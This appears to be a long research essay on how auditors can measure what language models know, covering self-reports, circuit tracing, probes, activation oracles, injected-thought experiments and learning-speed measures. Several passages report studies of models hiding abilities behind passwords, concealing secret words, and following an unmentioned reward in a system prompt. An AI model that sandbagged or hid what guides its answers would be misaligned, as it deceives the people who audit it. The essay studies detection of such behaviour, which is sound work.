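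Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models were concealing what they knew about their own behaviour, using a technique from surveys on embarrassing subjects. The model says only how many behaviours on a list it would engage in, and the researchers compare its totals with and without the sensitive behaviour on the list. The resulting predictions did not correlate with the models' actual behaviour, so the models probably lacked the knowledge as well as being reluctant to admit to some behaviours.

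Models' predictions about themselves can be more flattering than their predictions about AI agents in general and still be more accurate. In the evaluation with exam points, the predictions models made from a description were on average only two percentage points too low for themselves, but 31 points too high for AI agents in general. Across all nine evaluations, however, models' description-based predictions about themselves were 19 points too low.

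Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking about AI agents in general when direct measurement is impossible. That may work for a typical model, but it does not help an auditor who suspects a particular model is unusual.

### Large new changes and small standing differences

Most of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the studies measured. Suppose a model gives way 20% of the time on chemistry, 30% on history and 40% on law, and predicts 30% for all three. Its prediction matches its average, but Blandfort and Pawar would score it as zero because it doesn't predict where it gives way more. Vaugrante and colleagues instead asked models how harmful they were overall, which a model could answer correctly without being able to identify the topics on which it behaved worst.

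The experiment with Macbeth is closer to Blandfort and Pawar's, because the models had to say which attributes mattered more. Random weights made the trained models unlike any others, so when the original model failed to guess those weights, that was good evidence that the trained models had learned something specific.

Plunkett and colleagues also asked about new agents, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, for whom the models had no trained preferences. The correlations were 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini, and they rose to 0.71 and 0.70 after training on correct reports. But the researchers did not compare these results with other models' answers. Any model might guess Jean Valjean's preferences, so the results do not contradict Blandfort and Pawar.

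New tendencies may also be easier to report if training stores them as a push in one direction, because that push can be active even while the model answers a question about itself. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the rate at which a model does something across many situations may instead exist "only procedurally", in the weights that produce the behaviour, and not appear in the activity behind any single answer. Models can sometimes report a concept that researchers inject into their internal activity, but that concept is present while they answer.

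Another experiment fits this explanation. Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict features of its own next response, such as its second word. Its accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, but the average correlation for its self-reported rates barely moved, from 0.18 to 0.19. They hypothesize that the information might be available inside the model even though the model does not use it in its answers.

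Shenoy and colleagues compared new and existing behaviours more directly. When they added two behaviours to a model after training the adapter, the model reported them 22% and 26% of the time. When the starting model already had the behaviours, the rates were 8% and 10%. Without an adapter, they were zero. The adapter was trained to describe how each copy differed from the starting model, which may explain the lower rates for existing behaviours. The existing behaviours also came from earlier fine-tuning, so they may be easier to report than tendencies from ordinary training.

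These studies do not separate the size of a change from how recently it happened. To do that, researchers could train copies of a model to gamble 50%, 55%, 60% or 80% of the time and ask each copy how often it gambles. They could then see how far apart two copies' rates have to be before each copy's answers fit its own behaviour better than the other's. If the answers got worse after long training on unrelated material while the gambling rates stayed the same, recency would matter too.

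## Evidence from inside the network

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59 to get 95. When asked how it did this, it replies that it added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the calculation inside the network and found a different method.

To add 36 and 59, the model works along two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer, roughly by treating the problem as "something near 36 plus something near 60", and arrives at "near 92". The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

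The model's explanation is partly right, since it mentions adding 6 and 9, and the model has memorised what those digits give. But it leaves out the estimate and describes carrying a 1 instead, much as Polanyi's cyclist rides well but has the wrong idea of how she keeps her balance. The researchers found the same two paths when they traced the conversation containing the explanation, so the model had not switched methods. They suggest that it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them in some other way.

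Nobody could have discovered this from the model's answers, because both methods give 95.

### How the tracing works

Single neurons are hard to interpret because most are involved in many unrelated tasks. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for part of the network, built from 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. For a given prompt, the researchers graphed which features influenced which others. They tested this graph as a hypothesis by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

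The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no written sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is close to what Davies required for tacit knowledge, since the same component helps to produce both the answers to sums and the dates in citations.

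The substitute does not reproduce the original exactly, and nobody can interpret the difference. It also copies the original's attention patterns without explaining them, so a graph cannot show why the model drew on one word rather than another. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Because the method leaves so much out, a graph is better evidence that a mechanism exists than that one is absent. The two paths are well supported, but the model could still do some carrying in a part the graph misses.

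Other researchers describe addition differently. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating the helix. Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* describes a module that places numbers on several circles and solves a small problem on each. For 6 + 8, it separately finds the sum's remainders when divided by 2, 5 and 10. These accounts may partly describe the same thing, because finding the last digit of a sum amounts to counting around a circle with ten places. An auditor would have to decide how detailed a correct explanation should be before marking a model's explanation right or wrong.

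### Reading a board from a list of moves

A researcher who has a guess about what a network represents can test that guess with less work by using a probe. The best-known example uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

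In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves in Othello. Its training data contained only lists of moves such as "E3", with no board or rules. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves and another from about 110,000 championship games. The version trained on random games predicted an illegal move only 0.01% of the time and the championship version 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorization cannot explain this accuracy, because a version trained without any games that opened with C5, which make up a quarter of all possible games, still made errors only 0.02% of the time.

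Othello-GPT cannot answer questions about the board, just as the chess network cannot describe what people overlook. Li and colleagues therefore trained probes to read from its internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activity for each option and picks the option with the highest sum. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer, so it can combine the activity in more complicated ways. The table gives the error rates for Othello-GPT's best layer. For comparison, always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time.

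| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The first row is a control. Even an untrained network preserves some trace of the moves it receives, and a probe can learn to work out part of the board from that trace. But the same nonlinear probe did far better on the trained networks, so training must have put the information into a more usable form.

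### What a probe score is worth

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed another check in 2019, which they called a control task. Suppose a probe reads the part of speech of each word from a model's activity. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "table" is always a 7, for instance, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. They mean nothing, so it can succeed only by memorising words. If it gets 97% of the parts of speech right and 95% of the random labels, its first score is unimpressive. (Description-length versions of probing also take into account how hard the property was to learn.)

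Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each probe with a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best that anyone could do with the full input:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For Othello, Garg's floor is a program that records who placed each disc but ignores colour changes. It gets 80% of squares right. A linear probe for black, white and empty gets 74%, so the share recovered is (0.74 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80), or −0.30. That probe gives no evidence that the network tracks colour changes.

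In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg used a linear probe to identify whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than its colour. The probe got 99% of squares right, against a floor of 81%. The network has to predict moves for whoever is next, so whose disc it is matters more than its colour. Shanks and St. John's information criterion applies here too, because the first linear probes looked for something the network had not represented in that form.

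Garg's baselines also weaken some claims about how models represent people. Published probes predicted users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's internal activity with 94% to 98% accuracy. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases in the same conversations scored 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal these attributes, so the probe results do not show whether the model represents its users at all.

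A low probe score can also be misleading. Garg trained networks to combine the results of several scientific studies, and probed them for how precise the studies were overall. On a new kind of data, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the highest possible score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information. The share recovered rose slightly, from 78% to 82%, so the lower score didn't show that the representation had got worse.

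### Changing the board

A probe can also find information that the network never uses. A model might encode how many words a customer has written, and a probe could read that count perfectly even though the count has no effect on the model's forecasts. To rule this out, researchers have to change the encoded information and see whether the output changes.

Li and colleagues did this by editing Othello-GPT's activity until the probe read a different board. If *x* is the activity and *L* measures how far the probe's reading is from the new board, each step of the edit is

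*x*′ = *x* − *α* ∂*L*/∂*x*,

where *α* sets the size of the step. They would change a single square, such as E6 from white to black, and repeat the edit in each later layer, because those layers also draw on activity that still reflects the old board. The network's predictions then shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the new board.

Random damage would probably not have this effect. Changing one disc makes some moves legal and others illegal, depending on the discs around it, so the network must combine the edited square with the rest of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) notes that edits along directions found by linear probes also change the network's behaviour. It describes a two-step procedure in which the network updates its board and then uses it to find legal moves.

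That description fits some versions of the network better than others. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) points out that two different openings can lead to the same board, and so to the same legal moves. A network that relies on the board should treat the two openings alike. The version trained on championship games treated most such pairs differently, although it had passed the usual tests of predicting moves and reading the board with a probe. It also failed immediately when the researchers forced detours from its preferred moves, while the version trained on random games played almost perfectly.

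The championship version may have learned something closer to what good players do next than to the rules of Othello. An opening is evidence about who is playing, so remembering it can help a network predict human moves even when the board is the same. If so, the failure shows that the network does not rely on the board alone, but not that it lacks a representation of the board.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar features of the board. This makes it unlikely that the original result was a quirk of one network, but the similarity is not evidence about how any of them uses those features.

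### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

A researcher must already know what a board is to build an Othello probe. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind searched the chess program AlphaZero for concepts that people did not already have. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without human games, and it cannot explain its moves in words.

AlphaZero explores many continuations before it moves. Schut and colleagues compared the network's activity along good and worse continuations, and searched for a direction that consistently separated the two. They kept a direction only if it was both teachable and novel. It was teachable if an earlier version of the network chose better moves in new positions after training on examples of the concept it represented. It was novel if it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

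Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions. All four improved. They may have improved partly by getting used to this kind of puzzle, and four players are too few to show how much others would learn. Still, the study shows how people could acquire knowledge from a system that cannot state it. The players learned from positions and moves, so they, like AlphaZero, could have picked up a concept without its ever becoming explicit.

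### Translating activity into words

Alexander Pan and colleagues took a more direct approach in 2024, with a method called LatentQA. They trained a language model to answer ordinary questions about another model's activity. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended the training to more kinds of question. Their oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model they want to study, the subject. They take a vector *v* from the subject's activity and add it to the oracle's activity *h* at a placeholder in the prompt, scaled to match:

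*h*′ = *h* + |*h*| *v*/|*v*|.

The oracle then receives a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" It trains on about a million examples with known answers, including questions about the subject's instructions and requests to predict the words before or after the text the activity came from.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading internal activity. In another test, they taught models facts about 100 invented people, then gave the oracle the activity from a prompt containing only a person's name. For the open models, the oracle got about 14% of the facts right, compared with 5% without oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it got 35% right. But the open models correctly answered over 80% of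 open-ended questions about these people. When a model is not concealing something, asking it may work much better than reading its activity.

Oracles also guess. To filter out guesses, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, asked each question ten times and trusted an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. On a secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 47% to 94% but left an answer for only 19% of the items. They also found an oracle that scored 50% on yes-or-no questions about sycophancy because it nearly always answered "No". Yet when given one sycophantic case and one other case, it assigned "Yes" a higher probability for the sycophantic one 83% of the time. Its answers failed to reflect information present in its probabilities, and the models that oracles are used to study often have a similar problem.

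### Whose knowledge is it?

An oracle is a language model with its own knowledge. If it reads the activity produced by the prompt "The currency of the United States" and answers "dollar", it may have recovered only the words of the prompt and supplied the answer itself.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two 8-billion-parameter models. On questions like the one about currency, a Llama model trained with LatentQA answered 64% correctly from the activity. The ordinary model, given only the text, also scored 64%.

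The researchers then taught a subject facts about invented people. When the people's names suggested where they came from, the translator got their country right 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts so that names were no longer a clue, it was right 3% of the time. When the facts were made-up words, it was never right.

The clearest result came from reversing the roles, so that the translator had learned about the invented people and the subject had not. A faithful translator should then have found nothing about them in the subject's activity. The translator still gave the correct answer between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the question. Those answers can only have come from the translator's own knowledge or from lucky guesses among the few possible answers.

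Translators can still convey some real information. Karvonen and colleagues also tested their oracle on shuffled facts it had never learned, and it recovered some of them. But an auditor has to check each case. Suppose an oracle reports that the haggling system has learned that buyers favour round numbers. Millicent Li and colleagues' experiment suggests that the auditor could, as a control, give the oracle activity from a copy of the system trained on records in which buyers have no such preference. If the oracle gives the same report, the report reflects what the oracle itself learned about buyers.

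An oracle can also miss something that is present in the network's activity. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes what the activity contains from what the oracle can put into words. An oracle's failure to mention something, like the subject model's, therefore does not prove that it is absent.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a translator of model activity without using questions with known answers. One model turns a vector of activity *h* into a description, and a second model turns the description back into a vector *ĥ*. Training reduces the error |*h* − *ĥ*|², so the description has to carry information about the activity.

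In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a system prompt indicating that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but descriptions of its internal activity mentioned it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in these descriptions, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activity. The model then gave odd numbers more often. Because the edit did not specify which number to output, this is good evidence that information about the reward guided the model's choice.

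The descriptions are much less reliable in detail. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that the Opus version's claims about the theme of a text held up 64% of the time, and its claims about details 24%. It also reports an experiment on a small model in which a pair of translators first learned deliberately false descriptions. After full training, the pair accounted for 68% of the variation in the activity, compared with 70% for a normal pair, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Most of the useful information may have been in the last part of each description, which usually quoted the final word correctly. A description can pass the reconstruction test and still be nearly all wrong, so experiments like the one with the reward are more convincing than a good reconstruction score.

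### Does the model notice?

Researchers can also add a pattern to a model's internal activity and ask the model about it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's activity after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words. He added the resulting vector to the model's activity in a new conversation, told the model he might be injecting thoughts, and asked whether it detected one.

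An answer counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, then named it correctly. Otherwise the model could have inferred the injection from what it had already written. With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. The injections also did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

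A report of an injection from this model is therefore strong evidence that one occurred, but a denial is not strong evidence against it. If researchers inject a concept in half of all trials, and the model detects 20% of injections with no false alarms, the probability of an injection after a denial is still 44%. In one failed trial, the injected concept "ocean" shaped the model's answer even though the model denied the injection: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

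Hints in the question strongly affect the answers. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", just two of 50 answers suggested the model had noticed the concept.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the experiment with open models. These are the results for Gemma 3 27B:

| Version | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports one when there is none | Reports and correctly names it |
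|---|---|---|---|
| Before training as an assistant | About 40% | 42% | – |
| Assistant | 11% | 0% | 5% |
| Assistant with its tendency to refuse removed | 64% | 7% | 24% |

Before it was trained as an assistant, the model claimed to detect injections just as often when there were none, so its 40% detection rate is not evidence that it could detect them. Assistant training gave it some ability to distinguish real injections from absent ones, but also seems to have taught it to deny having thoughts. Removing the internal direction behind refusals led to many more correct reports, along with some false alarms.

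Detecting an injected concept and naming it rely on largely different mechanisms. Naming is less surprising, because pushing a model towards "bread" in a late layer makes it likely to write "bread" anyway. To answer whether there was an injection, the model has to detect that its activity doesn't fit the conversation. An injection is a large, artificial disturbance, so a model that can detect one may still be unable to report the ordinary calculations behind its answers.

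One of Lindsey's criteria for introspection is that a report must depend on the state it describes. Researchers could test this in the addition example by weakening each path the model uses to add 36 and 59, such as the one that estimates the size of the sum, while making sure it still answers 95. Each time, they would ask again how it got the answer. If the model still describes carrying the 1 whichever path they weaken, its explanation does not depend on how it does the sum.

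## Speed of further learning as a measure of prior knowledge

Suppose researchers train Claude 3.5 Haiku to explain how it really adds 36 and 59. If it learns to explain other sums correctly from a few examples, it probably already had most of the necessary information. If that takes thousands of examples, the training probably supplied the information. Researchers say that training *elicits* an ability the model already had and *teaches* one it lacked.

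The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus used the same reasoning on his own memory in 1885. He memorised lists of nonsense syllables until he could recite them, waited, and then memorised them again. If this took less time than before, he must have retained something, even if he could no longer recite any of the list. He calculated

savings = (time to learn − time to relearn) / time to learn.

If a list takes 1,000 seconds to learn and 660 seconds to relearn a day later, the savings are 34%, about what Ebbinghaus found after one day. After a month he still saved about a fifth of the time. Practice at memorising could also speed up relearning, so the fairest comparison is with the time needed to learn a new list of the same kind on the same day.

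The difference between eliciting knowledge and teaching it matters in practice to an auditor. If a system fails every question about buyers but answers them well after training on three examples, anyone who can fine-tune it can bring out that knowledge with little effort.

### Loss as the length of a message

The number of training examples is a crude measure of learning, because some examples carry much more information than others. The answer to a four-option question gives only 2 bits to a model that is guessing, while a page-long solution may give it hundreds. Researchers can measure learning in bits instead, because a model's loss on an example is the length of the message needed to encode that example using the model's predictions.

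Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the answers to a list of questions he already has, and both have identical copies of a model. They can agree on a code that uses shorter messages for answers to which the model assigns higher probability. If the model assigns the correct answer a probability of *p*, Alice needs about −log₂ *p* bits to send it, which is 2 bits for a probability of 0.25 and 0.15 bits for 0.9. This number of bits is the model's usual loss on that answer, calculated with base-2 logarithms.

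After each answer, Alice and Bob train their copies on it in exactly the same way. The copies stay identical, and if the model is learning, later answers tend to take fewer bits. The whole message has length

*L* = Σ ℓ(*θ*ᵢ₋₁; *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ),

where *θ*ᵢ₋₁ stands for the model's weights before it trains on example *i*, and ℓ is its loss on the answer *y*ᵢ to question *x*ᵢ. Memorising an answer does not shorten the message, because Alice has already sent it by then. Statisticians call this prequential or online coding.

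Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, applied the method to Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which a probe learns random labels. They compared this probe with one that learns parts of speech, training both on the internal activity of ELMo, an early language model.

| Layer of ELMo | Accuracy, part of speech | Accuracy, random labels | Message, part of speech | Message, random labels |
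|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173,000 bits | 302,000 bits |
| Middle | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96,000 bits | 515,000 bits |
| Top | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115,000 bits | 717,000 bits |

In the lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on parts of speech, but the message for the random labels was 75% longer. In the middle layer, the accuracies differed by less than six points, but the message for the random labels was more than five times as long. The probe learned parts of speech faster because ELMo's activity contains a regularity that can be learned from few examples.

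Only the probe learns in this experiment, and ELMo stays the same. Researchers can train the model itself to measure how close it already is to some ability.

### Excess description length

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, start with the length of Alice's message and subtract what the fully trained model would need to encode the same number of new answers:

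EDL = Σ ℓ(*θ*ᵢ₋₁; *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) − *n* × *L*(test).

Here *n* is the number of training examples and *L*(test) is the final model's average loss on examples it has not seen. The subtraction removes what the model still can't predict, such as the mood of a particular buyer. The remainder, the excess description length, is the information the model learned from its training examples and can use on new ones.

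Suppose a model's losses on five examples are 2.0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 bits, and its final loss on new examples is 0.2 bits. The message length is the sum of the five losses, 3.0 bits. The final model would need 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 bit, so the EDL is 2 bits. A second model trains on 100 examples with an average loss of 1.0 bit and also ends at 0.2, so its EDL is 100 − 20 = 80 bits. Both models now perform equally well on the task, but the second had to learn 40 times as much information. The obvious explanation is that the first already had most of the ability.

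A low EDL is hard to interpret unless the model has also improved. If the correct answers to four-option questions are random, a model that gives each option equal probability has a loss of 2 bits per question before and after training, so its EDL is zero. A model that answered perfectly from the start would also have an EDL of zero.

Donoway and colleagues therefore also look at how EDL changes as the number of examples grows. In one of their simplified cases, a model has to learn *K* separate concepts, each example shows it one of them at random, and knowing a concept saves Δ bits whenever it comes up. The expected EDL is then roughly

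*K*Δ[1 − (1 + *n*/*K*)e^(−*n*/*K*)].

With 100 concepts that save one bit each, this gives an EDL of 0.05 bits per example after 10 examples, 0.30 after 179 and 0.10 after 1,000. EDL per example is low at first because a model that has learned only a few of the concepts does badly on most new examples. It falls once the model has learned nearly all of them, because further examples are redundant. A rise followed by a fall suggests that training taught the model the ability. If the model already had it, the first few examples would produce most of the improvement, and EDL per example should fall from the start.

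### How little training can be enough

*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) measured EDL on tasks including arithmetic, science questions and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had the relevant ability, a few bits from a single example were sometimes enough for it to reach a large part of its maximum performance. Teaching a model an ability it lacked, to a similar level, took orders of magnitude more information.

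To check that prior knowledge caused the difference, Donoway and colleagues first taught models a relevant skill, such as multiplication in operator notation. They report that this cut the information the models later needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and that the pattern of EDL changed from the one typical of teaching to the one typical of eliciting. This is better evidence than comparing tasks a model seems to know with tasks it seems not to know, since those tasks may differ in many other ways.

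Researchers can also limit how many of a model's parameters the training may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. Choosing the parameters better might reduce the number needed, so these figures are upper limits.

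*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that training 13 parameters raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of school maths problems from 76% to 91%. Those parameters take up 26 bytes, enough to store 26 letters of text but too little to hold a course in arithmetic. Across six maths tests, training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2%, so the 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the improvement.

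Some of this improvement may have little to do with maths. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the same model scored 88.2% on the school problems before any further training. If the difference between 76% and 88.2% comes from how the two studies posed the questions or marked the answers, the model may have gained most of its 15 points by learning how to present its answers. They also note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems during pre-training. If so, the 13 parameters may partly have helped the model use what it remembered.

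Examples, parameters and prompts are hard to compare with one another, but a computer program can contain any of them. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, therefore measure everything by the length of the program:

*C*(task at score *δ* | model) = length of the shortest program that uses the model and scores at least *δ*.

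Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but the length of any working program is an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote programs for maths, translation and following instructions, leaving standard software libraries out of the program length. They conclude that a few kilobytes are often enough to adapt a model to a task. Programs of 151 kilobytes gave strong performance on some tasks.

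Models that had only been pre-trained typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best scores. After companies' later training, far shorter programs were enough for equally strong performance. Whether a pre-trained model has an ability is therefore a matter of degree. A model that needs a two-kilobyte program is much closer to having the ability than one that needs two gigabytes, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues sensibly do not set a cut-off between them.

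The closest parallel to Ebbinghaus's experiment concerns individual facts. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B the code numbers of 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Before training, they asked the model for each code 50 times, with random sampling. They counted a fact as latent knowledge if at least one answer was correct, even if the model's most probable answer was wrong.

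The model learned facts with such a trace after an average of 2.9 passes through the training data, and other facts after 11.4. When at least a tenth of the 50 answers had been correct, it needed only one pass on average. Terms with more entries in a disease database were also easier to learn, but this does not explain the whole difference. Among equally common terms, the model was on average about 2.7 times as likely at any stage to learn a fact with a trace as one without.

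The model may have already partly learned some of the facts without a detected trace. If it gave the correct code a probability of 1%, all 50 answers would still be wrong about 60% of the time. Some of the 11.4 passes may therefore have strengthened weak memories, so the difference between facts the model had already learned and entirely new ones could be even larger.

### Models with a locked ability

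Researchers can check whether fast learning is a reliable sign of prior knowledge by using models they know have a hidden ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do a task well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned these models without the password and measured how much of the ability came back.

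For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. An auditor who expected a hidden ability to appear within ten examples would have wrongly concluded that the models lacked the knowledge to answer these questions. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that each multiple-choice example carries less information and is easier to memorise. Measuring the training data in bits instead of examples removes part of the difference, since 300 questions with four options give a guessing model at most 600 bits.

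The models did not fully recover if many of the demonstrations contained errors, however many demonstrations they saw. When the task was to explain what was wrong with a piece of code, training on reference explanations never brought a model back to its performance with the password, but training on explanations in the style it had used with the password nearly did. A model may therefore have an ability and still learn poorly from demonstrations in a style different from its own.

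Training on an easily recognisable subset of problems also unlocked good performance on other problems, and sometimes abilities behind a different password. This is strong evidence that the training elicited existing abilities, because examples of one skill are unlikely to have taught the model an unrelated one. An auditor can test an ordinary model the same way, by checking whether training improves it at something the examples do not cover.

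These models were small by current standards, and their abilities were hidden by fine-tuning that may have made only shallow changes. *The Elicitation Game* later used a different training method to make locked abilities harder to bring out. The success of a single demonstration in 2024 shows that fine-tuning can reveal a hidden ability quickly, but it doesn't set a general limit on how much training an auditor should try.

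### What else makes learning fast

A model may improve quickly because it has learned the format of the answers. If every answer in the training data begins with "The answer is", its loss will fall sharply once it learns to predict those words, even if it has learned nothing about the subject. Donoway and colleagues recommend calculating the loss only on the answer itself, such as the number that follows those words.

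Accuracy can also rise with very little instruction. According to *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a few examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the accuracy gap between using no examples and using many correct ones. Random labels can show a model what kind of answer to give but not which answers are right, so the knowledge behind the extra correct answers must already have been in the model. Learning a format is a problem for the auditor when it lowers the loss without making the answers more accurate.

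A model can also learn quickly because it only has to choose among a few possible rules. Donoway and colleagues point out that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all reasonable responses to "What is 2 + 2?", and a single example can show which kind the user wants. An example that eliminates seven of eight equally likely rules removes 3 bits of uncertainty.

The same can happen when the model is choosing between claims about the world. Suppose the haggling system considers it equally likely that buyers favour round numbers and that they avoid them. It might learn the answer from one example without having known it beforehand. The auditor can test for this by training another copy on reversed answers, in which buyers avoid round numbers. If that copy learns equally fast, the speed shows only that the system was ready to learn either answer. If the copy trained on the true answers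 learns much faster, the system probably already leaned towards them.

Finally, a model may quickly assemble a new ability from others it has. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models with up to a billion parameters on educational web pages, leaving out the fifth of the text with the most medical content. They then trained these models on articles from PubMed, a medical database. The largest model, whose original training had used about 20 billion tokens, needed only about 100,000 more to match the loss on PubMed text of a model trained on the unfiltered web pages.

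That model can't have memorized documents it was never trained on, but it could use what it had learned about biology and English, along with any medical text that the filter missed. It also had an advantage in the comparison, because the unfiltered model had no extra training on PubMed articles and their style. Matching the unfiltered model's loss may therefore have required much less medical knowledge than it seems.

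Fast relearning after unlearning does not by itself show that a model kept the knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a model treated with a popular unlearning method returned to its original loss on biology text after 50 training steps. This could be savings, since the method may have hidden the knowledge without removing it. But Glarou and Jaggi applied the same method to models that had never seen the filtered medical documents, and these also caught up quickly. To show that some knowledge survived, researchers have to compare the model with one that never learned the material.

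### Slow learners that may have the knowledge

The training method can make the same model seem to learn quickly or slowly. With 13 trainable parameters, Morris and colleagues' model reached 91% when rewarded for correct answers, but only 83% when trained to imitate written solutions. Imitation needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model imitating a solution also has to learn its irrelevant details, while a reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

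EDL has the same weakness. If researchers make each adjustment to the weights ten times smaller, the losses fall more slowly and Alice's message usually gets longer, even though the model starts with the same knowledge. An EDL of 80 bits therefore depends on the training method as well as the model and the set of examples.

Chance and prompt format can also affect the results of fine-tuning. *Rethinking Speech Foundation Model Fine-tuning* (2026) found that the same pre-trained speech model, trained with the same settings, fully activated an ability with some random seeds but not with others. An auditor who ran the training once could have reached either conclusion. In *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, Chapman (2024) found that fine-tuning a model with one prompt format did not show how well it could do when the same information was arranged differently.

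In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Je and Raffel (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 30 tasks and found that some needed only dozens of examples to match people, while others needed thousands. The model's accuracy before training did not reliably predict how many examples a task would need. Llama tended to learn a task faster when the examples called for similar changes to its weights. Comparing how fast one model learns two subjects is therefore a poor way to measure what it already knew about them. It may learn about chemistry faster than about haggling because the chemistry examples resemble one another more.

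A rule that matters only occasionally can also be hard to detect in an average. If knowing that people like round numbers saves the haggling system one bit on 5% of offers, it saves only 0.05 bits per offer on average. The auditor may miss such a small improvement unless she measures those offers separately.

Glarou and Jaggi's main experiment gives a reason not to treat slow learning as proof of ignorance. They trained another billion-parameter model on the filtered pages, but every 50 steps they also showed it medical documents and adjusted it to make it worse at predicting them. It later needed 2.09 million tokens to match the unfiltered model on PubMed, about 20 times as many as the model trained only on the filtered pages. This shows that earlier training can make a model learn a subject more slowly than if it had never seen the material, though it doesn't show whether the model retained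 any medical knowledge.

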